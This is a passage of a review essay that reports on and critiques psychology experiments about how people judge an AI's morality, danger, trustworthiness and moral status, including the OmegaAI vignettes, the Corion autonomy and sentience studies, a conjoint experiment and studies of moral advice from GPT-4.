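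The moral upgrades in Pilots C and D test the third step more directly. If better motives make an AI seem safer, telling people that it has become much more moral should reduce its danger rating. In Pilot C, the upgrade that made OmegaAI more caring greatly improved its morality rating, but its danger rating barely changed (4.10 to 4.12), with a Bayes factor of 0.082, strong evidence of no change. The danger rating did not fall in Pilot D either (3.90 to 4.05), but the upgrade there also made the AI seem more intelligent, which could have hidden a reduction.

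Higher morality reduced perceived danger in Studies 1a and 1b, but participants in those studies compared a highly moral AI with a very immoral one. In Study 1a, they rated the immoral AI's danger at 4.69 and the moral AI's at 4.01. In Study 1b, the ratings were 5.39 and 4.11. Yet in all four studies, the AI that was supposed to be very moral had a danger rating between 4.01 and 4.12, almost exactly the middle of the scale and about the same as an ordinary chatbot's.

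By contrast, Tom's danger rating in Study 1a was only 1.98 when he was highly moral. People thought he was almost harmless but still saw some danger in a highly moral AI. The ratings were much closer when both were immoral, at 4.54 for Tom and 4.69 for the AI, even though Myers and Everett suggest that immoral humans seem especially dangerous because people suspect them of cruelty.

This result weakens another of the researchers' concerns, that people perceive danger mainly when an agent wants to hurt them and so overlook an AI that might cause harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. Participants still saw moderate danger in an AI they had just read was exceptionally caring, so they don't seem to assume that a machine without malice is safe. They may have been thinking of accidents, or of criminals getting hold of it.

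### What the Study 3 regressions show

Myers and Everett base the link between motives and danger mainly on Study 3. They used regression to test whether participants who expected a larger improvement in an agent's moral competence or moral motivation also expected different changes in trust and danger. Each coefficient in the table is the difference in trust or danger, in slider points, associated with one extra point of competence or motivation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

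| Expected improvement in | Trust, analysed separately | Trust, with the other held constant | Danger, analysed separately | Danger, with the other held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 0.08 | −0.22* | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Moral motivation | 0.51* | 0.66* | −0.26 | −0.36* |

If two participants expected the same improvement in competence, but one expected motivation to improve by 10 points more, the model predicts that this person would also expect 6.6 points more trust and 3.6 points less danger. Among participants who expected the same improvement in motivation, those who expected more moral competence trusted the agent less. Myers and Everett interpret this as suspicion of an agent that learns more about morality without caring more about it. That is plausible, but the result is less secure because the coefficient for competence changes sign when motivation is added to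 the model, which can happen when two predictors are closely related.

The figures in the table probably describe Tom, not OmegaAI. The models allowed competence and motivation to have different effects for the two agents, and the main coefficients in such models often apply only to the baseline agent. The pattern of standard errors suggests that this was Tom. For the models with one predictor, adding the differences that Myers and Everett report gives AI coefficients for trust of about 0.43 for competence and 0.69 for motivation. The corresponding coefficients for danger are about −0.01 and −0.24. For the models with both predictors, Myers and Everett report only that the differences between the agents were not significant, so the important coefficient of −0.36 may be somewhat larger or smaller for an AI.

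Even if we accept −0.36 and treat it as a causal effect, better motives would offset only part of the added danger. Participants expected OmegaAI's motivation to rise by 14.19 points on average, which would reduce perceived danger by

14.19 × 0.36 ≈ 5.1 points.

Participants expected danger to increase by 12.80 points overall. The estimated increase would have been about 18 points if they had not expected the AI's motives to improve.

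The effect may not be causal, because Myers and Everett did not randomly assign people to believe that the AI's motives had improved. Someone who likes new technology might expect better motives, more trust and less danger, without any of these beliefs causing the others. Someone else might decide that the AI is trustworthy and then conclude that it means well. Participants also gave all their answers on similar sliders in one sitting, so people who tend to choose extreme answers could create a correlation between ratings of motivation and trust.

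The regressions also can't show that greater power made the agent seem more dangerous, which is half of the explanation. They contain no measure of how much harm participants thought the agent could do, and everyone in the study had read that it became more intelligent. An experiment could test this by describing two equally intelligent AIs, one that can only answer questions and one that controls a city's electricity. Some participants would read that the AI cares about people, and others that it does not. If the explanation is right, the AI's motives should affect perceived danger much more when it controls the electricity.

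### Capable robots as threats

Myers and Everett write that in earlier research on people's fear of capable machines, greater competence "straightforwardly increases perceived threat", and they cite two studies of robots. Neither appears to support so simple a conclusion. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, examined the effect of a robot's perceived autonomy, not its competence. The other study, by Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016), refers in its title to the "interactive effects" of a robot's ability and its anthropomorphism, or human likeness, which would mean that the effect of ability depends on how humanlike the robot is.

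Autonomy is a poor proxy for competence in this kind of research. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* points out that researchers use "autonomy" to mean several different things. People who hesitate to deal with an autonomous robot may dislike having less control over it or feel threatened by its intelligence. The upgrade in Pilot D is ambiguous in the same way.

The robot research by Złotowski and colleagues is still useful because it distinguishes threats to human safety and resources from threats to people's identity and their sense that humans are unique. Good motives would not remove all of these threats. An accountant might expect a superintelligent AI to take her job without thinking that it wishes her any harm. She could read that the AI had become extraordinarily caring and still rate it as dangerous as before. Worries like hers could explain why the moral upgrade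 in Pilot C did not reduce perceived danger, but a single question about danger can't separate them from a fear of being attacked.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Most psychological research on trust in AI builds on a model of trust between people that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, and argued that it depends on how much ability, benevolence and integrity people see in that person. Ability is the skill to do what is needed, benevolence is goodwill towards the person giving the trust, and integrity is a commitment to principles which that person accepts. A client might trust an accountant because she knows tax law, wants the client to do well and would refuse to falsify the accounts.

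Myers and Everett match moral competence with ability, and moral motivation with benevolence and integrity. In Study 3, motivation predicted trust better than competence did, so they suggest that perceived benevolence may matter more than perceived ability when people decide whether to trust an AI. But moral competence is only a small part of ability. An accountant's ability, for example, is mostly knowledge of tax, and being able to explain why fraud is wrong adds little to it. The regressions left out the AI's general intelligence, which is much closer to what Mayer and colleagues meant by ability.

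In Study 1a, the highly intelligent AI scored 1.59 points higher on trust than the unintelligent one, and the highly moral AI scored 1.58 points higher than the immoral one. Morality mattered slightly more than intelligence in Study 1b, where the moral upgrade raised trust by 2.10 points and the intelligence upgrade by 1.80. It also mattered more in Pilots C and D. For Tom, the difference in Study 1a was much larger, with morality adding 4.00 points and intelligence 0.67. People seem to base their trust in a man mainly on his character, but competence can matter about as much as character when they judge a machine.

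*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, distinguishes performance trust, which is confidence that a system works reliably, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. People can have moral trust in a system whether or not it has any real motives. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on an AI, not truly trust it, because trust requires a relationship with someone capable of goodwill. Everett, Claessens and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust anyway. In one preprint, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

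The review also distinguishes between judging a system trustworthy, being willing to rely on it and actually relying on it. In Mayer's model each leads to the next, but perceived risk can prevent this. Everett and colleagues note that people sometimes say they trust an AI and then don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or they think the risk is too high. A gain in intelligence like the one in Pilot D might therefore improve an AI's reputation without making people more willing to use it.

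How much competence and morality matter also depends on the system. Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint by Claessens and Everett, *Trust in artificial intelligence is agent-specific and multidimensional*, which examined trust in AI in general and in 20 particular systems. People tended to trust an AI more if they thought it performed well or if they thought it was ethical and sincere, but performance predicted trust more strongly for systems such as Google Maps, and morality did for autonomous killer drones. Everett and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, though less strongly for robots and chatbots than for automated vehicles and general algorithms.

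These findings are correlational, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Everett co-authored the preprint, the review and the nine British studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The findings may still explain some of the disagreement among participants in the British studies. Apart from the vaccine story in Pilot B, the descriptions of OmegaAI said little about what it was for. After a breakthrough in its intelligence, a participant who imagined something like a navigation app could reasonably trust it more, while one who imagined a weapon could reasonably fear it more.

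## Experiments on autonomy, sentience and moral status

Reading that an AI is intelligent, acts on its own or has feelings makes people somewhat more likely to think that harming it would be wrong. This is a judgment about the AI's moral status (whether its interests count), not about whether the AI is morally good. Research on the moral status of AIs usually begins with how much of a mind people think an AI has.

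### How much mind people see in real AIs

In a 2007 study of mind perception, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds on two dimensions. One is mental agency (as distinct from moral agency), which covers planning and acting, and the other is experience, which covers sensations and feelings. According to the theory that grew out of this work, people hold something responsible mainly if they think it has agency, and want to protect it mainly if they think it has experience. Participants in the 2007 study rated a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about the same as a dead person on experience.

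Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate 26 entities, including 14 real AIs, on both dimensions and on moral agency and moral status. All four scales ran from 0 to 100.

| Judgment | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental agency | Jennie, a robot dog (22) | Cicero, a game-playing program (39) | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner (5) | Jennie (17) | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23) | Tesla Full Self-Driving car (55) | 94 |
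| Moral status | Roomba (18) | Jennie (36) | 95 |

Participants thought that AIs could plan a little but feel almost nothing. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience about the same as a rock's, but its moral agency about the same as a cat's.

Participants did not attribute the most moral agency or moral status to the AIs with the most impressive abilities. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a strategy game of negotiation, and its mental agency score was close to a toddler's. Yet of the other AIs, only the Roomba and AlphaZero, which beats the best human players at chess and Go, scored lower on moral agency. Cicero and AlphaZero also scored lower on moral status than the three chatbots. Ladak and colleagues suggest that moral agency may depend partly on how much harm a machine can do, since a self-driving car can kill people and a mental health chatbot can damage its users. Participants read that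 Cicero uses deceptive strategies, but they did not rate whether it was a good or bad agent. The survey covered responsibility for bad outcomes but not praise for good ones.

Mind perception explained only part of the moral ratings. Among the AIs, moral status was 4.3 points higher for every 10 extra points of perceived experience and 2.0 points higher for every 10 extra points of mental agency, holding the other dimension constant. Together, the two dimensions accounted for 18% of the variation in moral status and 11% of the variation in moral agency. Having a body may also matter, since the four AIs with the highest moral status (Jennie, a humanoid robot, a four-legged industrial robot and the Tesla) all had one. People don't always require a mind to grant moral status, as participants gave a river much more of it than any AI while attributing very little agency or experience to the river.

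These are only correlations, and someone might have believed Jennie had feelings because they already felt protective towards it. Experiments that vary an AI's description give better evidence of what changes people's judgments.

### Making an assistant autonomous or sentient

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments of this kind, with 2,702 US adults in total. All concerned Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The researchers first ran pilot studies to learn what people mean by autonomy and sentience. Participants associated autonomy with independence, free will and choosing one's own goals. They associated sentience mostly with pain, pleasure and moods, but also with self-awareness, free will and human-like intelligence. Telling people that an AI is sentient may therefore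 make it seem more independent and more intelligent too.

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy. Half of the 254 participants read that Corion could not turn itself on or act independently. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, Corion stayed off until somebody needed a new calculation. The other half read that Corion turned itself on when the breeze came, decided to stop doing calculations, and spent a long time reading about wind and heat instead. Both groups then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

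Participants rated Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience from 0 to 100. They used seven-point scales for the remaining questions, which were about AIs in general: whether people should treat AIs with respect and avoid damaging them without their consent, whether considerations of fairness apply to them, how harmful they might be to people, and whether governments should ban some kinds of advanced AI.

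As intended, the description raised Corion's average autonomy rating from 12 to 75. It also made Corion seem to have much more of a mind (*d* = 1.47) and seem much more sentient (*d* = 1.30), even though the text was about independence rather than feelings. The effects on views of AI in general were far smaller. Participants who read about the autonomous Corion were more in favour of treating AIs well (*d* = 0.44) and thought AIs were more harmful (*d* = 0.28).

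In Experiment 2, another 256 people read about a Corion that either felt nothing when the breeze came or felt intense pleasure and stayed content long afterwards. The average sentience rating was 6 for the first version and 69 for the second. Participants also rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy, which the researchers had not described. This makes the first two experiments hard to interpret, because a change in people's attitudes could come from the trait they read about or from the one they inferred.

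The researchers therefore varied both traits in Experiment 3, in which each of the 741 participants read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 people but left the words "autonomy" and "sentience" out of the descriptions, in case participants already understood them differently.

The next table gives the effects on attitudes to AI in general as Cohen's *d*. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

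| Attitude to AI in general | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should treat AIs well | 0.44* | 0.22* | 0.24* | 0.24 | 0.41* | 0.28* |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33* | 0.14 | 0.18* | 0.26* | 0.26* | 0.24* |
| AIs may be harmful | 0.28* | 0.24* | 0.11* | 0.32* | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
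| Support for bans | 0.12 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.30* | −0.15* | under 0.1 |

Autonomy and sentience both raised moral status slightly. The researchers conclude that sentience raised it more. Experiment 3 clearly supports this, but in Experiment 4, which had the most participants, the two traits had almost the same effect on views of how people should treat AIs. Sentience's advantage was much larger in ratings of Corion's mind. In Experiment 4, it explained 49% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 11% for autonomy.

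The researchers also averaged the effects across all four experiments, getting a *d* of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages overstate the effects on moral attitudes because they include ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience, traits participants had just read about. Without those ratings, sentience still had the larger average effect.

In Experiment 4, participants were least in favour of treating AIs well if their Corion had neither trait. Support was clearly higher if it had one trait, but having both did not raise support significantly further. People may need only one reason to start taking an AI's interests into account.

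Autonomy made AIs seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2, where participants weren't told whether Corion was autonomous and tended to assume it was. When the description specified whether Corion was autonomous, sentience had no detectable effect. This suggests that people fear an AI's autonomy more than its sentience, although the researchers note that Experiment 3 also took place after the release of ChatGPT, which may have changed people's reactions. The results also make it plausible that OmegaAGI seemed more dangerous after its upgrade partly because it had become autonomous, not just more intelligent.

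The effects on support for bans were inconsistent. Sentience increased support in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4, while autonomy never had a significant effect. Reading about one imaginary assistant may not be enough to change someone's view of AI policy. The questions about moral status have the same problem, because participants read about Corion's feelings but then said how people should treat AIs in general. The effects could have been larger if the questions had been about Corion itself.

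### Choosing which AI would be worse to harm

An experiment like this can handle only a few traits, because each new one doubles the number of descriptions. Eleven traits with two versions each would need 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048. A conjoint experiment avoids the problem by varying many traits at random and asking people to choose between the results. Market researchers use the method to learn which features of a product matter most to buyers. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, used it to compare 11 features of AIs. It worked as follows:

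1. Each of the 1,163 US participants saw a table describing two AIs, with seven features drawn from the 11.
2. A computer set the level of each feature at random, usually to "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent".
3. The participant chose the AI that would be more morally wrong to harm, then repeated the task with new pairs until they had made 13 choices.
4. The researchers calculated how much more often participants chose AIs with a high level of a feature than AIs with a low level.

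Suppose that participants chose AIs with no autonomy 45% of the time. (This starting figure is invented.) The measured effect of autonomy was 10.6 percentage points, so they would have chosen highly autonomous AIs

45% + 10.6% = 55.6% of the time.

The computer set every feature independently, so autonomous AIs were no more likely than others to have emotions or a human-like body. The 10.6 points therefore measure the effect of autonomy alone.

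| Feature | From "not at all" to "to a great extent" (percentage points) | From "somewhat" to "to a great extent" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on moral judgments | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| Expressing emotions | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Recognising emotions | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| Cooperating with humans | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Trying to avoid damage | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Using human language | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Autonomy | 10.6 | 4.4 |
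| Complexity of its program | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Intelligence | not tested | 8.4 |

The other two features were body and purpose. Having a human-like body rather than no body added 15.9 points, and AIs built for companionship scored 8 to 12 points higher than those built for other purposes.

Every feature made it seem worse to harm an AI, but acting on moral judgments and expressing emotions each had more than twice the effect of autonomy. The effect of intelligence is easy to underestimate because Ladak and colleagues did not describe any AI as having none, since an AI needs some intelligence to recognise emotions or use language. An increase from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" had about the same effect for intelligence as for cooperation, and nearly twice the effect it had for autonomy.

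Earlier research on intelligence and moral status had mixed results. Ladak and colleagues cite one experiment in which a robot's capacity to think made no difference to how much moral consideration people gave it. In another, people told to destroy a robot were less destructive if it seemed intelligent. There is also evidence that people think it worse to harm more intelligent extraterrestrials. The conjoint result, which comes from a large sample, adds to the evidence for a positive effect.

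The paired-choice experiment cannot show how much moral status people think any AI has. Participants had to choose one AI from each pair, even if they thought destroying an AI was no worse than breaking a plate. The percentages show only what raises or lowers an AI's rank relative to other AIs. The 26-entity survey suggests that people give even high-ranking AIs little moral status, since respondents rated even Jennie below an ant.

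### Whether good behaviour earns moral status

The effect of moral judgment links whether an AI is good to whether it matters morally. Participants read how far each AI "behaves on the basis of moral judgments about what is right and wrong". Many probably took a high level of this, or of cooperation, as a sign of good character. If so, people think it is worse to harm a good AI than an indifferent one. But the moral judgment feature doesn't measure only goodness, because a fanatic also acts on moral judgments, and an AI needs some moral understanding to act on them at all.

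In the conjoint experiment, acting on its own moral judgments increased an AI's moral status more than any other feature did. Moral typecasting, a theory Kurt Gray and Wegner proposed in 2009, predicts the opposite. It holds that people tend to see others either as agents who do right and wrong or as patients to whom right and wrong are done. An AI that acts on its own moral judgments looks like an agent, so people should find it harder to see as a victim.

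The researchers have explained this in two ways. In the 2024 paper, they group moral judgment and cooperation with expressing and recognising emotions as "prosocial" features. They suggest that people see AIs as a threat and grant moral status only to those that show good intentions. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier version of the same research, Ladak, Harris and Anthis argued instead, from the same data, that people give an AI more moral status the more human it seems in mind, body and behaviour.

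The data do not settle which explanation is right, because participants never rated how threatening the AIs were. The prosocial explanation also uses "prosocial" loosely, since a swindler can be very good at recognising emotions and an AI that expresses emotions might express contempt. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half said they had chosen AIs whose features made them seem more human. That fits the earlier explanation better, though the sample is tiny. A clearer test would include AIs that express human emotions but intend harm, and well-meaning AIs that don't seem human at all. If participants care about good intentions, they should choose to protect the well-meaning ones.

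### Present and future AIs

Most people have never encountered an AI as advanced as the imaginary ones in these experiments, and their views of present systems may not apply to more advanced ones. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, asked 283 US adults the same questions about AIs that existed in 2021 and AIs that will exist in the future. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the minds of present AIs at 36 on average and those of future AIs at 55. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the AIs' feelings were worth the same as human feelings, they gave an average of 1.92 for present AIs and 3.15 for future ones. This second difference is large (a *d* of about 0.8, calculated from the published standard deviations and correlation), but even the average for future AIs is below the midpoint of 4.

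Pauketat and Anthis conclude that people expect future AIs to differ from present ones in their emotions but not much in their thinking. If so, people would grant future AIs more moral status because they expect them to feel more, without expecting them to be much more intelligent. The article supports this with a factor analysis, which groups questions that the same people tend to answer similarly. Answers about thinking in present and future AIs formed one group, while answers about emotion formed two. But the single group only shows that people who rated present AIs' thinking highly also tended to rate future AIs' thinking highly. The average rating could still be much higher for future AIs, just as taller children tend to stay taller than their classmates while all of them grow.

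The survey also didn't describe future AIs, so participants could have imagined better versions of their phone's assistant or androids from a film. Science-fiction fans credited future AIs with more of a mind and gave more weight to fairness towards AIs, so fiction may have shaped some of the answers. Participants aged 18 to 25 rated the value of future AIs' feelings at 3.61 on average, compared with 1.84 among the 22 participants aged 58 to 76. The survey predates ChatGPT, so some of what participants pictured as the future may now be ordinary.

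### Whether the traits affect goodness and status alike

Myers and Everett's participants rated a more intelligent AI as more moral, and participants in the conjoint experiment thought it worse to harm a more intelligent AI. Intelligence is the only one of the three traits that has been shown to raise both judgments. The evidence comes from different people in different countries, so it does not show that the same person would make both judgments, or that one judgment leads to the other.

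Autonomy raises both the moral status people give an AI and the harm they expect from it, so people can evidently grant that an AI's interests count while becoming more wary of it. The effect of autonomy on perceived goodness is less certain, because the study that made OmegaAI an autonomous general intelligence also changed its intelligence. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites earlier research in which autonomy made AIs seem more competent but less warm. Warmth is only part of good character, but this suggests that autonomy might raise an AI's moral status while lowering its perceived goodness.

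The same earlier research found that autonomy made AIs seem less capable of pain and pleasure, but the autonomous Corion seemed more sentient. The kind of autonomy may explain the difference. Corion used its autonomy to read about the weather, which looks like curiosity. An AI that used it to ignore its users might seem cold, and participants might judge both its character and its feelings differently.

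Sentience raises moral status too, but the Corion experiments did not measure whether people thought a sentient AI was good. People might expect a machine that can suffer to sympathise with others who suffer, or to resent being blamed and made to work overtime. Sentience had no consistent effect on perceived harm, but this doesn't show which they expect, since a well-meaning AI can still be dangerous.

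None of these studies varied all three traits separately and asked about both goodness and moral status. The conjoint experiment came closest, since it varied intelligence, autonomy and emotional expression independently, but it asked only which AI would be worse to harm. The Corion experiments varied autonomy and sentience independently but kept the assistant's abilities the same. In December 2025, the Corion researchers still listed the interaction of these traits with intelligence as future work.

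A study that varied intelligence, autonomy and sentience together would need eight descriptions of an AI. It would also need many participants, because the combined effect of autonomy and sentience on how people think AIs should be treated was not significant with 741 people and became clear only with 1,451. The larger experiment had about 363 people for each of its four descriptions, so eight would require about 2,900. Each participant would rate how moral the AI is and how wrong it would be to harm it. Their answers would show whether people who infer goodness from intelligence also grant the AI more moral status, and whether they still do so when it acts on its own or feels nothing.

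## How people judge the moral advice and decisions of AI systems

In vignette studies, people read how intelligent an AI is and have to imagine the rest. In other studies, they read what an AI has written about right and wrong, or a description of a decision it made, and say what they think of it. This is closer to how people encounter AI in everyday life, but most of the questions are about what the AI wrote or decided rather than the AI itself. Someone might agree with everything a chatbot says about caring for an elderly parent and still think it cares about nobody. People can also consider someone kind without taking their advice.

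### Moral explanations judged blind

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked people about both the answers and who wrote them. In an ordinary Turing test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version in 2000, but saw that a machine could fail it by giving noticeably better answers than a human. So they also suggested a comparative test, which the machine passes if judges think its answers are at least as moral as the human's.

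To run both tests, Aharoni and colleagues collected explanations of why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The human explanations came from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course, and raters picked the best ones. GPT-4 wrote the others, and the researchers kept its first attempt each time. Then 286 US adults read the explanations in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous, by choosing one of the two or stating no preference.

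The table shows how many more times, out of ten, the average participant chose GPT-4 than the student.

| Question | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | 0.10 (not significant) |

GPT-4 easily passed the comparative test, but its lead for intelligence was nearly three times its lead for being a better person, and it had no real lead for compassion. Participants who found an author's reasoning more impressive did not necessarily conclude that the author cared more. Similarly, the OmegaAI studies by Myers and Everett found that greater intelligence improved ratings of an AI's moral understanding more than ratings of its motives.

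The ratings are weak evidence of how people see machines, however, because almost everyone thought they were judging humans. Only seven participants guessed that some of the explanations came from an AI. GPT-4's explanations were also about a quarter longer than the students', which may have made them look more thoughtful.

Participants then learned that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, and tried to identify it. Half of them got at least seven out of ten right, and 80% were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 did not pass for human. They most often mentioned word choice and length as clues. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's explanations may also have helped participants identify them.

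Finally, participants answered questions about AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Although they had just preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of the students, they rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62 on average, a little below the midpoint. They were also fairly reluctant to ask a chatbot for moral advice (2.38).

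That can be consistent, because a machine can explain why robbery is wrong better than an undergraduate does without surpassing humans in moral intelligence. Some participants may have thought moral intelligence requires a conscience or experience of life. Their answers also varied a lot (the standard deviation was 1.29), so the average probably combines people who thought it quite possible for a machine to surpass humans in this way with people who ruled it out.

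### Advice from a known source

The moral Turing test, an early study, used a model from 2023, student writers, and participants who had rarely talked to a chatbot. Later studies compared AI with stronger human writers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They used 20 dilemmas the newspaper had published after the model's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style guide.

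In a pilot study, 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 members of the public judged the advice without knowing its source. Those who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. Those who had to choose between the two preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. Only the members of the public showed a clear preference for it, choosing it 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

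The main experiment tested whether people would still choose the AI's advice if they knew where it came from. It randomly divided 642 people into three groups, who chose the AI in the following proportion of cases:

- 27.4% when they saw only the dilemma, and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT
- 46.8% when they read both pieces of advice with the sources named
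- 53.7% when they read both with the sources hidden

Naming the source therefore reduced the share of people who chose the AI's advice by 6.9 percentage points. That drop is the best measure of prejudice against the AI, because the advice was identical in the last two groups. The 46.3% who chose Appiah's advice when the sources were hidden may have preferred what he wrote. The abstract describes them as showing "algorithm aversion", but they couldn't be averse to a source they didn't know about.

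The much larger rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second said which advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change of wording may explain some of the difference. The rise could also mean that reading good advice wins people over, but in four of the dilemmas, which were less emotional than the others, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. In those four, Appiah had told readers plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

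Other studies of how people judge the quality of moral advice have found much the same. Meincke and colleagues cite one in which people preferred ChatGPT's advice to professional advice columnists', and another in which they rated GPT-4o's moral guidance as more trustworthy and more correct than that of ordinary Americans, and even than Appiah's. People's high opinion of language models' moral advice has therefore held up in comparisons with better human advisers, but the research has not been updated for better models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the 2026 paper still used GPT-4.

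### A runaway mine train

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 US adults about a machine that acts rather than one that advises a person. In their story, a mine train that has lost its brakes and steering will soon hit a wall, killing the four miners on board. Switching the train to a side rail would kill one miner instead. Each participant read one of four versions and was asked whether it was permissible to divert the train (or to program a robot to do so) and whether it should be done.

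| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a statement that company engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. The small difference on the second question could easily be due to chance. But when an otherwise identical story mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot, fewer people thought it should divert the train.

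Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules once they are aware of the humans behind a machine, but their evidence is uneven. Support for diverting the train was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot and 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the robot whose makers the story didn't mention, and both differences are statistically significant. The corresponding differences from the human repairman were 4.8 and 7.8 points, and neither is significant. The study therefore shows fairly well that mentioning engineers changes how people judge a robot, but not that people hold engineers to a higher standard than the repairman. In every version, most participants approved of sacrificing one miner to save four.

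Chen and Xie offer two explanations. One is that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future accident, which may trouble people more than a single decision does. The other is that people may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' written comments give some support to the second explanation. About 12% of those who read about the programmed robot mainly objected that robots aren't moral agents, compared with about 8% of those whose story didn't mention engineers. However, a language model sorted the comments into themes, and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as tentative.

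The experiment did not measure whether people thought the robot was good or would trust it. Someone could approve of diverting the train while seeing the robot as just a complicated machine. But the experiment does reveal a factor missing from the OmegaAI vignettes, which included almost nothing about the people who built the AI. If one sentence about engineers can change whether people approve of an action, a sentence about developers might also change what people infer about an AI's motives.

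In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, a 2025 study, one participant wrote, without being prompted, that a surgical robot's morality "depends on what the person programming it" considers moral. On this view, the robot's intelligence would not affect how moral it is.

### Whether people approve more of a competent robot

The repair robot in the mine-train experiment was always "advanced" and "state-of-the-art", so the experiment can't show whether people approve more of a more capable machine's decisions. Two of the experiments on end-of-life care by Laakasuo and colleagues can test this. In one of them, 1,089 people read about a doctor responsible for an unconscious patient on life support. The doctor was either a man called John or a robot called JohnMed. Some people read that the doctor worked with great precision and that colleagues praised the doctor's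 abilities. Others read that the doctor made constant mistakes and that colleagues thought the doctor was not up to the job. Participants then judged a decision to turn off life support and a decision to keep it on.

Participants approved more of a doctor's decisions when the doctor was competent, and competence raised approval of the robot about as much as approval of the human doctor. When both were competent, participants approved equally of their turning off life support, which removed the gap that Laakasuo and colleagues had found in their earlier experiments. But participants now approved less of the robot than of the human doctor for keeping life support on. Doubts about a robot's competence are therefore only part of the reason people judge it more harshly.

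The other experiment had no human doctor. Its 1,097 participants read about a robot doctor that turned off life support. The robot's past predictions had been between 77% and 97% correct. Approval was higher when the robot was more accurate and when it could explain how it reached decisions, but both effects were tiny, each accounting for less than 1% of the differences in approval.

A reputation for competence did not help the robot nurse in the forced-medication experiments reported in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, though Laakasuo and colleagues write that it did affect how people judged the human nurse. They suggest that the results may differ because the patient in the nursing story was awake and refusing treatment. This makes sense if people think of competence as skill, because skill makes a doctor more likely to be right that a patient will never wake up but doesn't give a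 nurse the right to override a refusal.

For the same reason, the life-support result is limited evidence about whether people think the robot has good motives. People may approve more of a competent robot's decision just because they think it has the medical facts right, without believing that it cares about the patient. The researchers did not report asking whether people believed it did.

### Machines that weigh outcomes

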